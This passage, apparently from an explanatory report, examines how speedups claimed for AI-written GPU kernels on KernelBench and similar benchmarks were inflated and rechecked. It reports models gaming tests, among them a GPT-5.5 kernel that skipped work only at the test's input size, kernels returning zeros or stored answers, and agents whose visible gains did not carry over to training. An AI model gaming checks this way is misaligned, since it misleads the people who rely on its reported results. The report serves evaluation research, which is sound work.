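In October 2025 Guo and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong published tests of both the released kernels and the method behind them. They used the same type of GPU as Sakana AI but limited the work to KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. They ran the released kernels through KernelBench's open evaluation procedure. They also rebuilt the search from the February paper and used it to generate new kernels.

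| Level 1 results against ordinary PyTorch | Reported in February | Recheck of released kernels | Re-run of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a faster kernel | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speedup, all tasks | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Median speedup, successful tasks | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |

The recheck is strong evidence that the February totals were much too high for single operations. The typical released kernel was slower than the PyTorch code it was meant to replace. However, Guo and colleagues warn that the first column came from a closed evaluation script and is not strictly comparable with the others. The PyTorch versions and timing code also differed. The loss of 41 successes therefore includes both kernels that gave wrong results and correct kernels that were slower under the new conditions, and the totals do not separate the two.

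The results were more favorable against compiled PyTorch, with 60 of the released kernels running faster, compared with 69 in the February paper. Compiling does not always help, especially with simple operations, according to the February paper, so compiled PyTorch was often the easier baseline to beat.

The re-run is stronger evidence for the method than the recheck is for the kernels. The search still beat PyTorch on 49 of the 100 tasks with the known evaluator fault removed. The re-run was not an exact repetition, because the February paper left out some prompts and Guo and colleagues had to omit one technique for combining kernels. Some of the 49 successes may also be due to weak baselines, since the September paper later listed 19 of the 100 tasks as contaminated.

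As further confirmation, Guo and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.9 between the speedups of the released kernels and their own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any competent kernel achieves a large speedup on a task with a very inefficient baseline. Two quite different methods could therefore give highly correlated results.

### NVIDIA's review of the archive

In March 2026 a group at NVIDIA reviewed the archive to compare it with the group's own kernel-writing system. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used 59 KernelBench problems, chosen mainly because their operations are common in language models.

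For each problem, they took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and gave its code to a language-model reviewer. The reviewer chose one of four labels:

- "No issue" meant that the kernel did the intended work.
- "Minor issue" meant a small flaw that was unlikely to affect the speed, such as assuming that data always lie next to each other in memory.
- "Gaming" meant that the kernel skipped part of the work or exploited the test.
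- "PyTorch-only" meant that the code called PyTorch's existing functions and contained no new kernel.

The researchers accepted kernels with either of the first two labels. If a kernel received any other label, they moved on to the next fastest, until they found an acceptable kernel or ran out of candidates.

Two of the 59 problems had no correct kernel in the archive. The review accepted a kernel for 52 of the other 57, 28 without issues and 24 with minor ones. It rejected every candidate for the remaining five, three as PyTorch-only and two as gaming. The 52 accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13. Extreme values affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

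Finding those 52 kernels took 450 reviews, in which the reviewer rejected 398 candidates. These rejections show how misleading it would be to take the fastest "correct" kernel for each problem at face value. The 88% rejection rate can't be generalized to the whole archive, because the review started with the fastest kernels, where false results are most likely, and a few problems with long lists of unacceptable candidates could account for many of the rejections.

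The figure of 1.13 may still be too high. Hari and colleagues did not run the kernels and relied on Sakana AI's own timings. In the Hong Kong recheck, many kernels had turned out slower than those timings suggested. A reviewer that only reads code can also miss errors that appear when the code runs. On the other hand, Hari and colleagues were comparing the archive with NVIDIA's own system, so a low score for Sakana AI made their results look better. They reported mean speedups of 1.56 to 2.79 for that system, but it used newer language models and they measured running times differently. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which search method is better.

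### What was left of the claims

The general claim of 10- to 100-fold speedups did not hold up. The kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was incorrect. The large speedup for diagonal matrices was measured fairly, but against a bad baseline, so it is not evidence of expert-level kernel writing.

The February totals of 186 successful tasks and a median speedup of 1.52 are also no longer reliable, but nobody has published a full replacement. The September paper's average speedup of 1.49 comes from a different system and a smaller set of tasks. The Hong Kong recheck covers only single operations, and NVIDIA's review covers only 59 selected problems and includes no new timings.

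The claim that such a search can find correct and moderately faster kernels has held up. The Hong Kong re-run supports it, as does the recheck by Wiedemann and colleagues, in which the kernels for combined operations kept their average speedup. Guo and colleagues also compared a rebuilt version of Sakana AI's method with five others on 91 operations. Using Claude Sonnet 4, and counting the best of three runs, the rebuilt version beat PyTorch on 65 operations. Each of the other methods, including Guo and colleagues' own, beat PyTorch on 58 or fewer.

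Nearly all of this checking was possible because Sakana AI published the kernels. Programmers could run the advertised code immediately, and researchers could re-examine the same files more than a year later with different questions. When Hari and colleagues looked for earlier work to compare with, Sakana AI's archive was the only large public collection of KernelBench kernels with H100 results.

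Guo and colleagues found no full description of the evaluator in the February paper and had to infer the procedure from scripts in the archive. These scripts checked correctness on five random inputs and then measured speed with a standard PyTorch timer. Outsiders could therefore show that particular kernels failed, but could not trace how each of the 186 reported successes had been scored.

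## How speedups are measured and inflated

Sakana AI's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when its researchers excluded flawed tasks, although the kernels had not changed. Besides the kernels, a published speedup depends on the choice of tasks, the baseline, the timing code and the kind of average, any of which can make slow kernels look fast even if every kernel gives the right answer.

### KernelBench and its measure

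Many published speedup figures come from the 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced in *KernelBench* (2025). Each task is a piece of PyTorch code with fixed input sizes. The evaluator compares a new kernel's outputs with this code's outputs on five random inputs. If they match, it runs the kernel three times to warm up and then averages the times of 100 runs.

To combine correctness and speed, Ouyang and colleagues defined

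fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks).

fast_0 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, and fast_1 is the share on which a correct kernel beats PyTorch. A failed task lowers fast_1, and a false speedup of 374x raises it no more than a true one of 1.1x. However, fast_1 also fails to distinguish a kernel slightly slower than PyTorch from one ten times slower. In the first tests, in February 2025, the best model beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

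### Three averages of the same results

Suppose a search produces kernels for 100 tasks. On 99 of them, the kernels run at 0.9 times the speed of PyTorch. On the last task, a faulty kernel skips the work and gets a speedup of 374 times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (99 × 0.9 + 374) / 100 | 4.63 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9⁹⁹ × 374)^(1/100) | 0.96 |
| Median | Middle value | 0.9 |
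| fast_1 | 1 / 100 | 1% |

The arithmetic mean speedup is more than fourfold, but nearly all of that gain comes from one false result. The geometric mean suits ratios better. If one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, their geometric mean is 1, while their arithmetic mean is 1.25. False results still affect the geometric mean, however. With ten faulty kernels instead of one, it would be 1.64, and the median would still be 0.9.

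None of these figures measures the time a user would save. If PyTorch takes 1 millisecond per task, it finishes all 100 tasks in 100 milliseconds, while the new kernels take 110.

A median can also hide real gains. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a test of one DeepSeek model on KernelBench's 100 single operations, with one attempt at each. The researchers had decided in advance to require a median speedup of 1.2. The model produced 51 correct kernels with a median speedup of 1.0001, so the typical kernel was almost exactly as fast as PyTorch, but 12 of the 51 had speedups of at least 1.2.

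### What goes into the average

Most searches make many attempts and report only the fastest correct kernel. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this raises the reported result, using an example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5.4 for a single run and 7.1 for the better of two, and the best of all five is 9. The gain is real if the kernels are correct, because a user can keep the best one. But it also makes a system look better than an equally good one that had fewer attempts. With 100 samples per task, DeepSeek-V3 raised its fast_1 on KernelBench's short combinations of operations from 4% to 37%.

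Choosing the kernel with the fastest measured time favors kernels that random timing error made look faster. Suppose five kernels are exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measured time has a random error of about 3%. The fastest of the five will appear about 3.5% faster than the baseline on average, and the fastest of 100 about 7.5% faster. Timing the chosen kernel again and reporting only the new result removes this bias.

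Another choice is how to treat tasks where the search fails. Suppose a system tries five tasks, gets speedups of 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on four of them, and produces no correct kernel for the fifth.

| What the average includes | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| The four correct kernels | 0.99 |
| Only the kernels that beat PyTorch | 1.55 |
| All five tasks, with PyTorch wherever the new kernel loses or fails | 1.19 |

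Falling back to PyTorch is reasonable if users can do the same in practice. But an average calculated this way can never be below 1, so an average slightly above 1 is not evidence that the typical kernel is good.

Leaving out failures can make a stricter test look like an improvement. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on single operations. When they accepted only a tenth of the usual numerical error, the share of tasks with a correct kernel fell from 99% to 83%, but the average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the stricter test removed slow kernels, mostly for operations that add up many numbers and so accumulate rounding error. If the other kernels stayed the same, the 16 that dropped out had an average speedup of about 0.16.

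### Slow baselines

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists speedups from 409 to 1,958 over a slow PyTorch reference. For single inputs, the reference typically takes about 1.03 milliseconds and the new kernel 0.0025, a speedup of a little over 400. For batches of four, the reference takes about 3.6 milliseconds and the kernel 0.0030. The kernel is slower on these batches, but the speedup roughly triples because the reference slows down much more.

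Benchmark designers often write reference code to define the right answer, not to run fast. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, therefore uses a separate, optimized baseline for scoring. *KernelGenBench* (2026) includes tasks whose baseline is cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations.

Speedups from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *ForgeKernel* (2026), which describes a self-evolving kernel search, reports an average speedup of 1.835× on one public benchmark and 5.54× on 26 kernels from SOL-ExecBench. Each benchmark has its own baseline and averaging rule, so the higher figure doesn't show that the search did better on SOL-ExecBench.

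In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, compiled PyTorch was an easier baseline than ordinary PyTorch for single operations, as it was for the AI CUDA Engineer. DeepSeek-R1's kernels beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of these tasks and compiled PyTorch on 38%. The researchers explain that compiled code adds a small overhead every time it runs, which matters when the operation itself is very short. On entire networks, OpenAI's o1 beat compiled PyTorch on between 2% and 26% of tasks, depending on the compiler's settings. A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore greatly change the result they report.

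### Launch overhead, caches and timers

Launching a kernel takes a few millionths of a second, however little work it does. If a task is very small, this can take longer than the calculation. Suppose launching takes 0.010 milliseconds and the calculation takes 0.003. A new kernel that does the calculation twice as fast reduces the total from 0.013 to 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.13 times.

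Launch overhead can also exaggerate a gain. If an operation takes 0.010 milliseconds to launch and 0.003 milliseconds to calculate, five in a row take 0.065 milliseconds. A kernel that merges them needs only one launch and takes 0.025 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.6, even if it saves no other work. If the calculations took 1,000 times longer, the same merger would give a speedup of 1.003.

Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks were this small. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revised version, *KernelBench v0.1*, uses larger inputs for these tasks and smaller inputs for tasks that took more than 15 milliseconds, so that tasks in the first two levels take roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100.

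| Task | Original time (ms) | New time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Square matrix product | 0.347 | 3.81 |
| Batch of matrix products | 0.104 | 8.47 |
| ReLU | 0.013 | 6.97 |
| Sum | 0.0148 | 5.41 |

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero. The lab also repaired tasks with constant or nearly constant outputs. It kept some unusual tasks that METR had filtered out, because it judged that they reflected ordinary use or tested difficult cases.

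Repeated timing introduces a different error. A GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the evaluator times a kernel repeatedly on the same small input, later runs can read from the cache and finish sooner than they would in a real program, where other operations use the cache between runs. Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run by overwriting 256 megabytes of memory. They also fix the chip's clock speed, which otherwise varies with temperature and power use.

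A program can exploit the repetition more directly by saving its answer. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes searches that reported speedups of more than 1,000× because the kernel could return its stored output after the first run and still pass the correctness check. Its developers responded by adding explicit rules against such tricks to every agent's first prompt. Lin and colleagues go further and change the inputs' memory addresses before each run, so that a program cannot use an address to identify a previous input.

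Timers can fail because the main processor does not wait for the GPU. It puts work into a queue, called a stream, and carries on. A timer that stops too early measures only how long it took to submit the work, and a timer that measures only one stream misses work on others. Lin and colleagues found a program that recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, but the recording left out the calculation. The output was still correct because the program had done the calculation once while making the recording. The timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly.

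These problems are common enough to distort a whole benchmark. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agents on SOL-ExecBench, their checks flagged 14.5% of the submissions for exploiting the evaluator. Hari and colleagues found that including kernels that exploited the evaluator would have made their reported speedups up to 1.9 times as high.

### Lower precision

A kernel can also run faster by calculating with fewer digits. If a task supplies 32-bit numbers, the kernel can convert them to 16 bits, do the calculation and convert the result back. Whether this is cheating depends on the use. Lin and colleagues allow it if the output has the right format and meets a tight tolerance, since some tasks don't need full precision. The speedup is misleading if the PyTorch baseline has to run at full precision when users would have accepted lower precision from it too.

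A new kernel can appear to beat PyTorch by a wide margin simply by calling NVIDIA's library in TF32 mode, which the standard KernelBench baseline leaves off. In this mode, the matrix-multiplication units on recent NVIDIA chips, called Tensor Cores, take ordinary 32-bit numbers but multiply them with about three significant digits instead of seven. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can make large matrix products up to eight times faster, with a negligible loss of accuracy for running neural networks. A PyTorch user can turn on the same mode with one line of code.

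### Comparison with the hardware's limit

Some false speedups are physically impossible, and a short calculation can reveal them. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and it cannot do either faster than the chip allows. Its running time is therefore at least

max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Stanford's example is the product of two 4,096×4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

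1. The schoolbook method takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's peak rate of about 990 trillion per second, that takes at least 0.139 milliseconds.
2. Reading two matrices and writing one moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 101 million. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, that takes at least 0.030 milliseconds.
3. The larger figure is the limit, so any reported time below 0.139 milliseconds needs an explanation.

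A time below the limit may have a legitimate explanation. One level of Strassen's method would reduce the multiplication work by an eighth, and a program written for the case where one matrix is diagonal can skip nearly all of it. Lin and colleagues note that their automatic limit calculation considers only the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so it misses such shortcuts. They treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect the kernel, not as proof of cheating.

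The limit also gives a better target than the baseline does. If T is the kernel's time, B the scoring baseline's time and L the limit, Lin and colleagues calculate

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Across the SOL-ExecBench workloads, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with how close it came to the hardware's speed limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time possible on the hardware. *KernelShift* (2026) found something similar when it compared agents' kernels with experts' kernels. Some of the experts' kernels reached only 7–8% of the limit, and the best agents reached two to three times that. But no agent beat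 the experts' kernels from the KleidiAI library, which reached 43%. A large speedup may therefore only mean that the baseline was poorly optimized.

### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford measured how much the baseline and the test inputs had inflated KernelBench results. They had seven models write kernels: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model made five independent attempts at each task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel. They excluded three tasks whose output is always zero and reported geometric means over the tasks each model solved.

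Their two main changes were to turn on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline and to test each kernel on the original random inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The models had not seen the three scaled versions. A kernel had to pass on all four versions to count, but they still measured its speed on the original inputs.

GPT-5.5 did best, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. No model's average reached 1 at any of the three levels.

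| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Standard test | Hidden inputs only | TF32 baseline only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 | | 0.90 |
| Level 2: short combinations | 1.67 | | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Level 3: entire networks | | | | 0.92 |
| All levels | 1.43 | | | 0.88 |

At Level 2, the new baseline accounts for nearly all of the fall, because many of these tasks are mainly a large matrix product or convolution, which TF32 speeds up. The hidden inputs matter more at Level 1, where many tasks are simple enough for a kernel to skip the work. Judging by the overall average, Level 3 began at only about 1.1, so it could not fall as far.

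One kernel shows why the hidden inputs were necessary. KernelBench tests ReLU on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, and otherwise ran a real ReLU kernel. The code passed the standard test with a reported speedup of 374x but failed on negative inputs of that size. Tests with other input sizes would have missed the shortcut because the code ran the real kernel for those sizes.

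The hardware limit would also have exposed this kernel. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so reading it and writing the result moves about 12.9 billion bytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 chip that the researchers used. For a true speedup of 374, PyTorch would have had to take a full second, whereas Stanford's ReLU task takes 7 milliseconds on the older H100. Removing this one false result would lower GPT-5.5's geometric mean on Level 1 from 1.37 to about 1.29.

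The scaled inputs revealed a less obvious error in one kernel, which calculated variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can lose most of the significant digits. The kernel passed on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

The correct outputs of the three excluded tasks were always zero, so GPT-5.5 returned zeros, with reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235. As with the constant-output task in Sakana AI's results, no correctness test could reject those answers. Including the three tasks would have raised the model's Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

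Some false results still passed. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both changes. Both reviewers flagged six, and the researchers judged four of these to be false. One, from Kimi K2.6 with a reported speedup of 8.3, multiplied by the wrong entries of a list. It passed because the task's output was only an average over about a billion random products, which the error barely changed. Four out of 453 is reassuring, but the count excludes any faults that one or both reviewers missed.

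Part of the fall to 0.88 comes from a harder comparison, not from the removal of false results, because a kernel that keeps full 32-bit precision now has to beat a baseline that uses the less precise TF32 format. That baseline is right for users who would turn on TF32 anyway, but too strict for those who need full precision. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compile the PyTorch code, and they expect that compiling it would have made the baseline even harder to beat at Levels 2 and 3.

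A second experiment, with 16-bit numbers, supports this more moderate reading. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for these by default, so the baseline isn't artificially slow. GPT-5.5's average speedups were 0.90, 1.63 and 1.12 at the three levels. Zhang and colleagues explain that matrix products take less time in this format, so merging the steps around them saves a larger share of the total time. But only 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks had a correct kernel, compared with 99% in the main test, and the average leaves out the failures.

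### Newer models and repeated search

KernelBench-Verified tested single-turn generation, not evolutionary search. The models received no error messages or running times, and no attempt could build on another. The results show how much the standard test had overstated the speed of kernels generated this way, but not what a search with feedback would achieve.

Newer results with feedback are much better. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenEvolve with two other kinds of search, AIDE and MLEvolver, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on KernelBench's 50 entire networks with 100 rounds per task. AIDE searches a tree of candidates. MLEvolver, the researchers' own system, refines one program at a time and gives the model short notes on every earlier attempt.

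| Search with GPT-6 Sol | Average speedup (geometric mean) | Tasks with a kernel faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1.41 | 70% |
| AIDE | 1.85 | 78% |
| MLEvolver | 2.99 | 94% |

The first correct kernels were about as fast as PyTorch on average, so nearly all of the gain came from later rounds. The open version of AlphaEvolve's method gained the least, but the researchers had an interest in showing that their own system was better.

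Tam and colleagues guarded against several of the faults described above. They kept the reference output in memory until the check ended, so that a new kernel could not reuse it, and rejected programs that changed the precision settings. They also used median running times, which occasional delays affect less. But they appear to have compared kernels with PyTorch in full 32-bit precision, without TF32, and to have relied on an instruction in the prompt to prevent shortcuts that work only for particular input values. Their speedup of 2.99 is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.92 on the same networks. A user who turns on TF32 would probably see a smaller gain.

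In their study of agent teams, Wang and colleagues had a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, work for 12 hours at a time on a task from KernelBench-Verified, a network called SwinMLP that uses 16-bit numbers. Single agents reached an average speedup of 3.58, and teams of ten that shared notes reached 6.74. These speedups are far above what GPT-5.5 averaged in one turn, but they come from only one task, which the researchers chose for a study of long searches.

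Even with feedback on repeated attempts, a model can write code that is slower than the baseline. When Hari and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write low-level code for 59 KernelBench problems, its average speedup after repeated attempts was 0.40, so the kernels took two and a half times as long as PyTorch. The average rose to 1.27 when the model could write in a compact language designed for kernels, and to 1.56 when it also received estimates of the hardware's limit. The model and the number of attempts were the same in all three cases, so the improvement came from the tools that people built around the model.

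## How kernels are tested for correctness

A speedup is useful only if the kernel gives correct answers, and checking them is harder than it sounds. Evaluators allow for rounding differences, and faulty kernels, some with very large speedups, have passed because of this tolerance.

### Why outputs need not match exactly

Computers round the result of every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, but a kernel may add a million of them. Fast kernels also split a sum among many threads, which changes the order.

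Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the usual PyTorch rule for comparing outputs. Every number in the output must satisfy

|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|,

where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. The relative part allows larger errors in larger numbers. The absolute part is necessary because a sum that should be exactly zero may come out as 0.0000001, and no sensible relative tolerance would accept that.

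Researchers disagree about how large the tolerances should be. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six checkers whose tolerances ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. For 32-bit numbers, KernelBench now uses 0.0001 for both the absolute tolerance a and the relative tolerance r.

Comparing a kernel's output with PyTorch's can be too strict a test. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) tried a textbook matrix-multiplication kernel on a KernelBench task in which each output is a sum of about a million products. The kernel failed, differing from PyTorch by up to 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks what each rounding loses and adds it back, the difference fell to about 0.03 and the kernel passed. Five other kernels failed only because they multiplied in the less precise TF32 mode, and they passed at full precision.

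Li and colleagues run the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measure how far the results differ, and allow a new kernel an error of up to about four times that difference, instead of using a single fixed tolerance. If this would require a relative tolerance above 0.001, they leave the case undecided.

### An all-zero answer that passes

An absolute tolerance stops working when the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance itself. One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials in the row. Martínez and Sorensen show that a kernel can pass this task by filling its output with zeros:

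1. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and e, or about 2.718.
2. The sum of 393,216 such exponentials is at least 393,216.
3. Each correct output is therefore at most e/393,216, or about 0.000007.
4. The test accepts errors of 0.0001, about 14 times the largest possible output, so zero is always close enough.

The same kernel would fail on shorter rows. The outputs in a row add up to 1, so with 1,000 numbers per row they average 0.001, ten times the absolute tolerance. The zeros would also fail under a purely relative tolerance, since each is wrong by 100%.

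Kernels with less obvious errors passed the same task. One skipped half the outputs, another stored every value one place too far along, and a third left out a step that makes threads wait for one another.

### METR's audit of the tasks

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025, describes an audit of KernelBench's 250 tasks. At the time, the benchmark accepted absolute errors of up to 0.01. A kernel that returned only zeros would therefore pass a softmax test with inputs between 0 and 1 on any row of at least 272 numbers, because every correct output would be below 0.01.

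METR removed 45 tasks for one or more of these reasons:

- All the outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can be as large as the answer.
- The outputs barely changed with the random seed, so a kernel could save one answer and return it for new inputs.
- The outputs were nearly uniform along some dimension, which made the task unrealistically easy to speed up.

Some of these tasks had constant answers. The mean of a softmax over n numbers is always 1/n, because the outputs add up to 1. Another type of task subtracted 2 from each input and applied ReLU, which gives zero for every input below 2. Others averaged so many random numbers that the result was almost the same each time. METR repaired some tasks instead of removing them, for example by varying the network's weights.

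METR also added 14 harder tasks based on more recent systems. Five came from the language model DeepSeek-V3, two from Llama, four from image and video generators, and three from alternatives to the standard language-model design.

An automated search then tried to speed up the tasks. It ran eight attempts at a time, each starting from the reference code or an earlier attempt, chosen by speedup. With up to 300 attempts per task, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81. Taking the best kernel from any of the tested models raised the average to 2.01.

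These results are for early 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones. They are also not comparable with the later figure of 0.88 for GPT-5.5, because METR scored a task as 1 if no kernel beat the reference, while the later test included slow kernels in the average and used a faster baseline.

The task filters did not catch every false result. METR also discarded 17 solutions that its timer could not measure reliably, and one that was implausibly fast. The fast kernel had apparently received reused memory that still held the reference's answer, as in the Sakana AI case. METR found it by inspecting solutions manually, and warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably flawed too.

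### Wafer's 104-fold speedup

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a false result from the company's own kernel-writing agent. The agent's kernel merged a matrix product, dropout, and a softmax, and it ran 104.89 times faster than PyTorch on an AMD chip.

The kernel's request for fast on-chip memory exceeded the chip's limit by 256 bytes. The system software ran it anyway, so part of the calculation used invalid data and the output was meaningless. It still passed, for the same reason that zeros pass the softmax task. A softmax over 16,384 numbers gives outputs of about 0.00006, and the test accepted errors of up to 0.001.

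Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel finished in 0.020 milliseconds. Computing the matrix product alone in that time would have required about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, far more than the chip can do at that precision. They reran their existing checks, and the kernel passed again.

They then added a determinism check, which runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs. The invalid data changed from run to run, so the kernel failed the check. A newer version of AMD's software will not launch the kernel.

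The determinism check needs no tolerance, so it can detect differences between runs even when the outputs are small. But it only tests whether a kernel gives the same output each time, so a kernel that always returns zeros would pass. The check can also reject an acceptable kernel whose threads add numbers in whatever order they finish, though this seems to be rare. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) found such additions in only one of 100 kernels.

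Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also measured how well a determinism check finds races. A race occurs when threads use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it, so the result may depend on timing. The researchers had an agent insert synchronization faults into working kernels, which gave 143 faulty versions that ran. The check caught 92 of these, 90 just by repeating the run and two by delaying some threads.

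Of the 51 missed faults, 31 had no effect on the output. The other 20 involved threads within the same group of 32, whose relative timing the tool could not change. In three large kernels from existing systems, the researchers found four causes of inconsistent results, at least two of them clear bugs. Three of the four appeared consistently only with added delays, so repeating the test a few times without delays could easily have missed them.

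### Tests with other inputs

Held-out tests can expose errors that a fixed set of inputs misses, as the hidden scaled inputs did in KernelBench-Verified. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports an earlier audit of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The auditors took three generated kernels per task, had a language model look for flaws and write a test for each suspected flaw, and checked the tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

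Whether new inputs expose an error can depend on their size. Sarkar planted an error in a softmax kernel that affected only rows that did not fill the kernel's last block of memory. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with awkward sizes such as 3 or 1,025. Because the error was planted, the experiment doesn't show how often language models make it. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) similarly concludes that choosing what to test matters more than the exact tolerance.

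Li and colleagues ran varied tests on 229 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, and 35 gave wrong outputs. They also audited kernels from several collections and found that each of six existing checkers rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed the audit. A stricter checker can therefore lower a system's score by rejecting correct kernels as well as incorrect ones.

### Gains that disappear in training

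A correct kernel can run faster on its own without speeding up the program that uses it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference that they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026). They gave agents 43 kernel tasks and 100 rounds to improve each kernel. The agents saw only the speedup of the kernel run by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete network and measured how fast the network trained.

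In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations, the visible speedup was above 1 but training was no faster or the training test failed. Without any safeguard, the rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of search to 57.8 after 100.

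Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases "reward hacking", but many may involve no exploit or error. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a correct kernel that makes it 1.5 times faster speeds up training by only about 0.7%, which ordinary timing noise could hide. A kernel without a backward pass would also fail in training, even if it did everything the visible test required. The 73.8% figure is good evidence that isolated speedups often fail to carry over to training, but it is not an estimate of how many kernels are faulty.

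The researchers tested one safeguard, asking the model to review its earlier attempts for signs that it was exploiting the test. The table shows the share of optimizations that produced a visible gain but no real one. It includes ten programming-contest problems for which the agents saw only some of the test cases.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
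| After 10% of rounds, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of rounds, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of rounds, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score gave the lowest rate for kernels and the highest for contest problems. Reviewing after 15% of rounds helped with kernels while 10% and 20% did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. With only three trials per setting, chance may explain much of the pattern, so the study doesn't establish that self-review is a reliable safeguard.

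*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own tools and instructions. The measured rate fell over successive versions, even though the selection process had not used kernel tasks. The experiment could not show which changes caused the drop.

A held-out test can only find the kinds of errors it covers. In their later work, Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but it accepted many invalid programs. The suite could not have revealed this problem because it contained only valid programs.

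### Proofs for 100 kernels

A proof can cover every permitted input instead of a sample. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke et al., 2026) introduced a language in which a programmer writes a GPU kernel together with a statement of what it must compute. A proof checker accepts the kernel only if the statement follows from the code.

For a matrix product, the statement is that each output equals the sum of the products of matching entries in a row of one matrix and a column of the other. A simple kernel calculates that sum in a loop. The programmer adds the claim that, after l steps, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. The checker confirms that the claim is true before the loop starts and that each step keeps it true, so the total must equal the full sum when the loop ends. Kuiper also checks that threads stay within their allocated memory and that no races occur.

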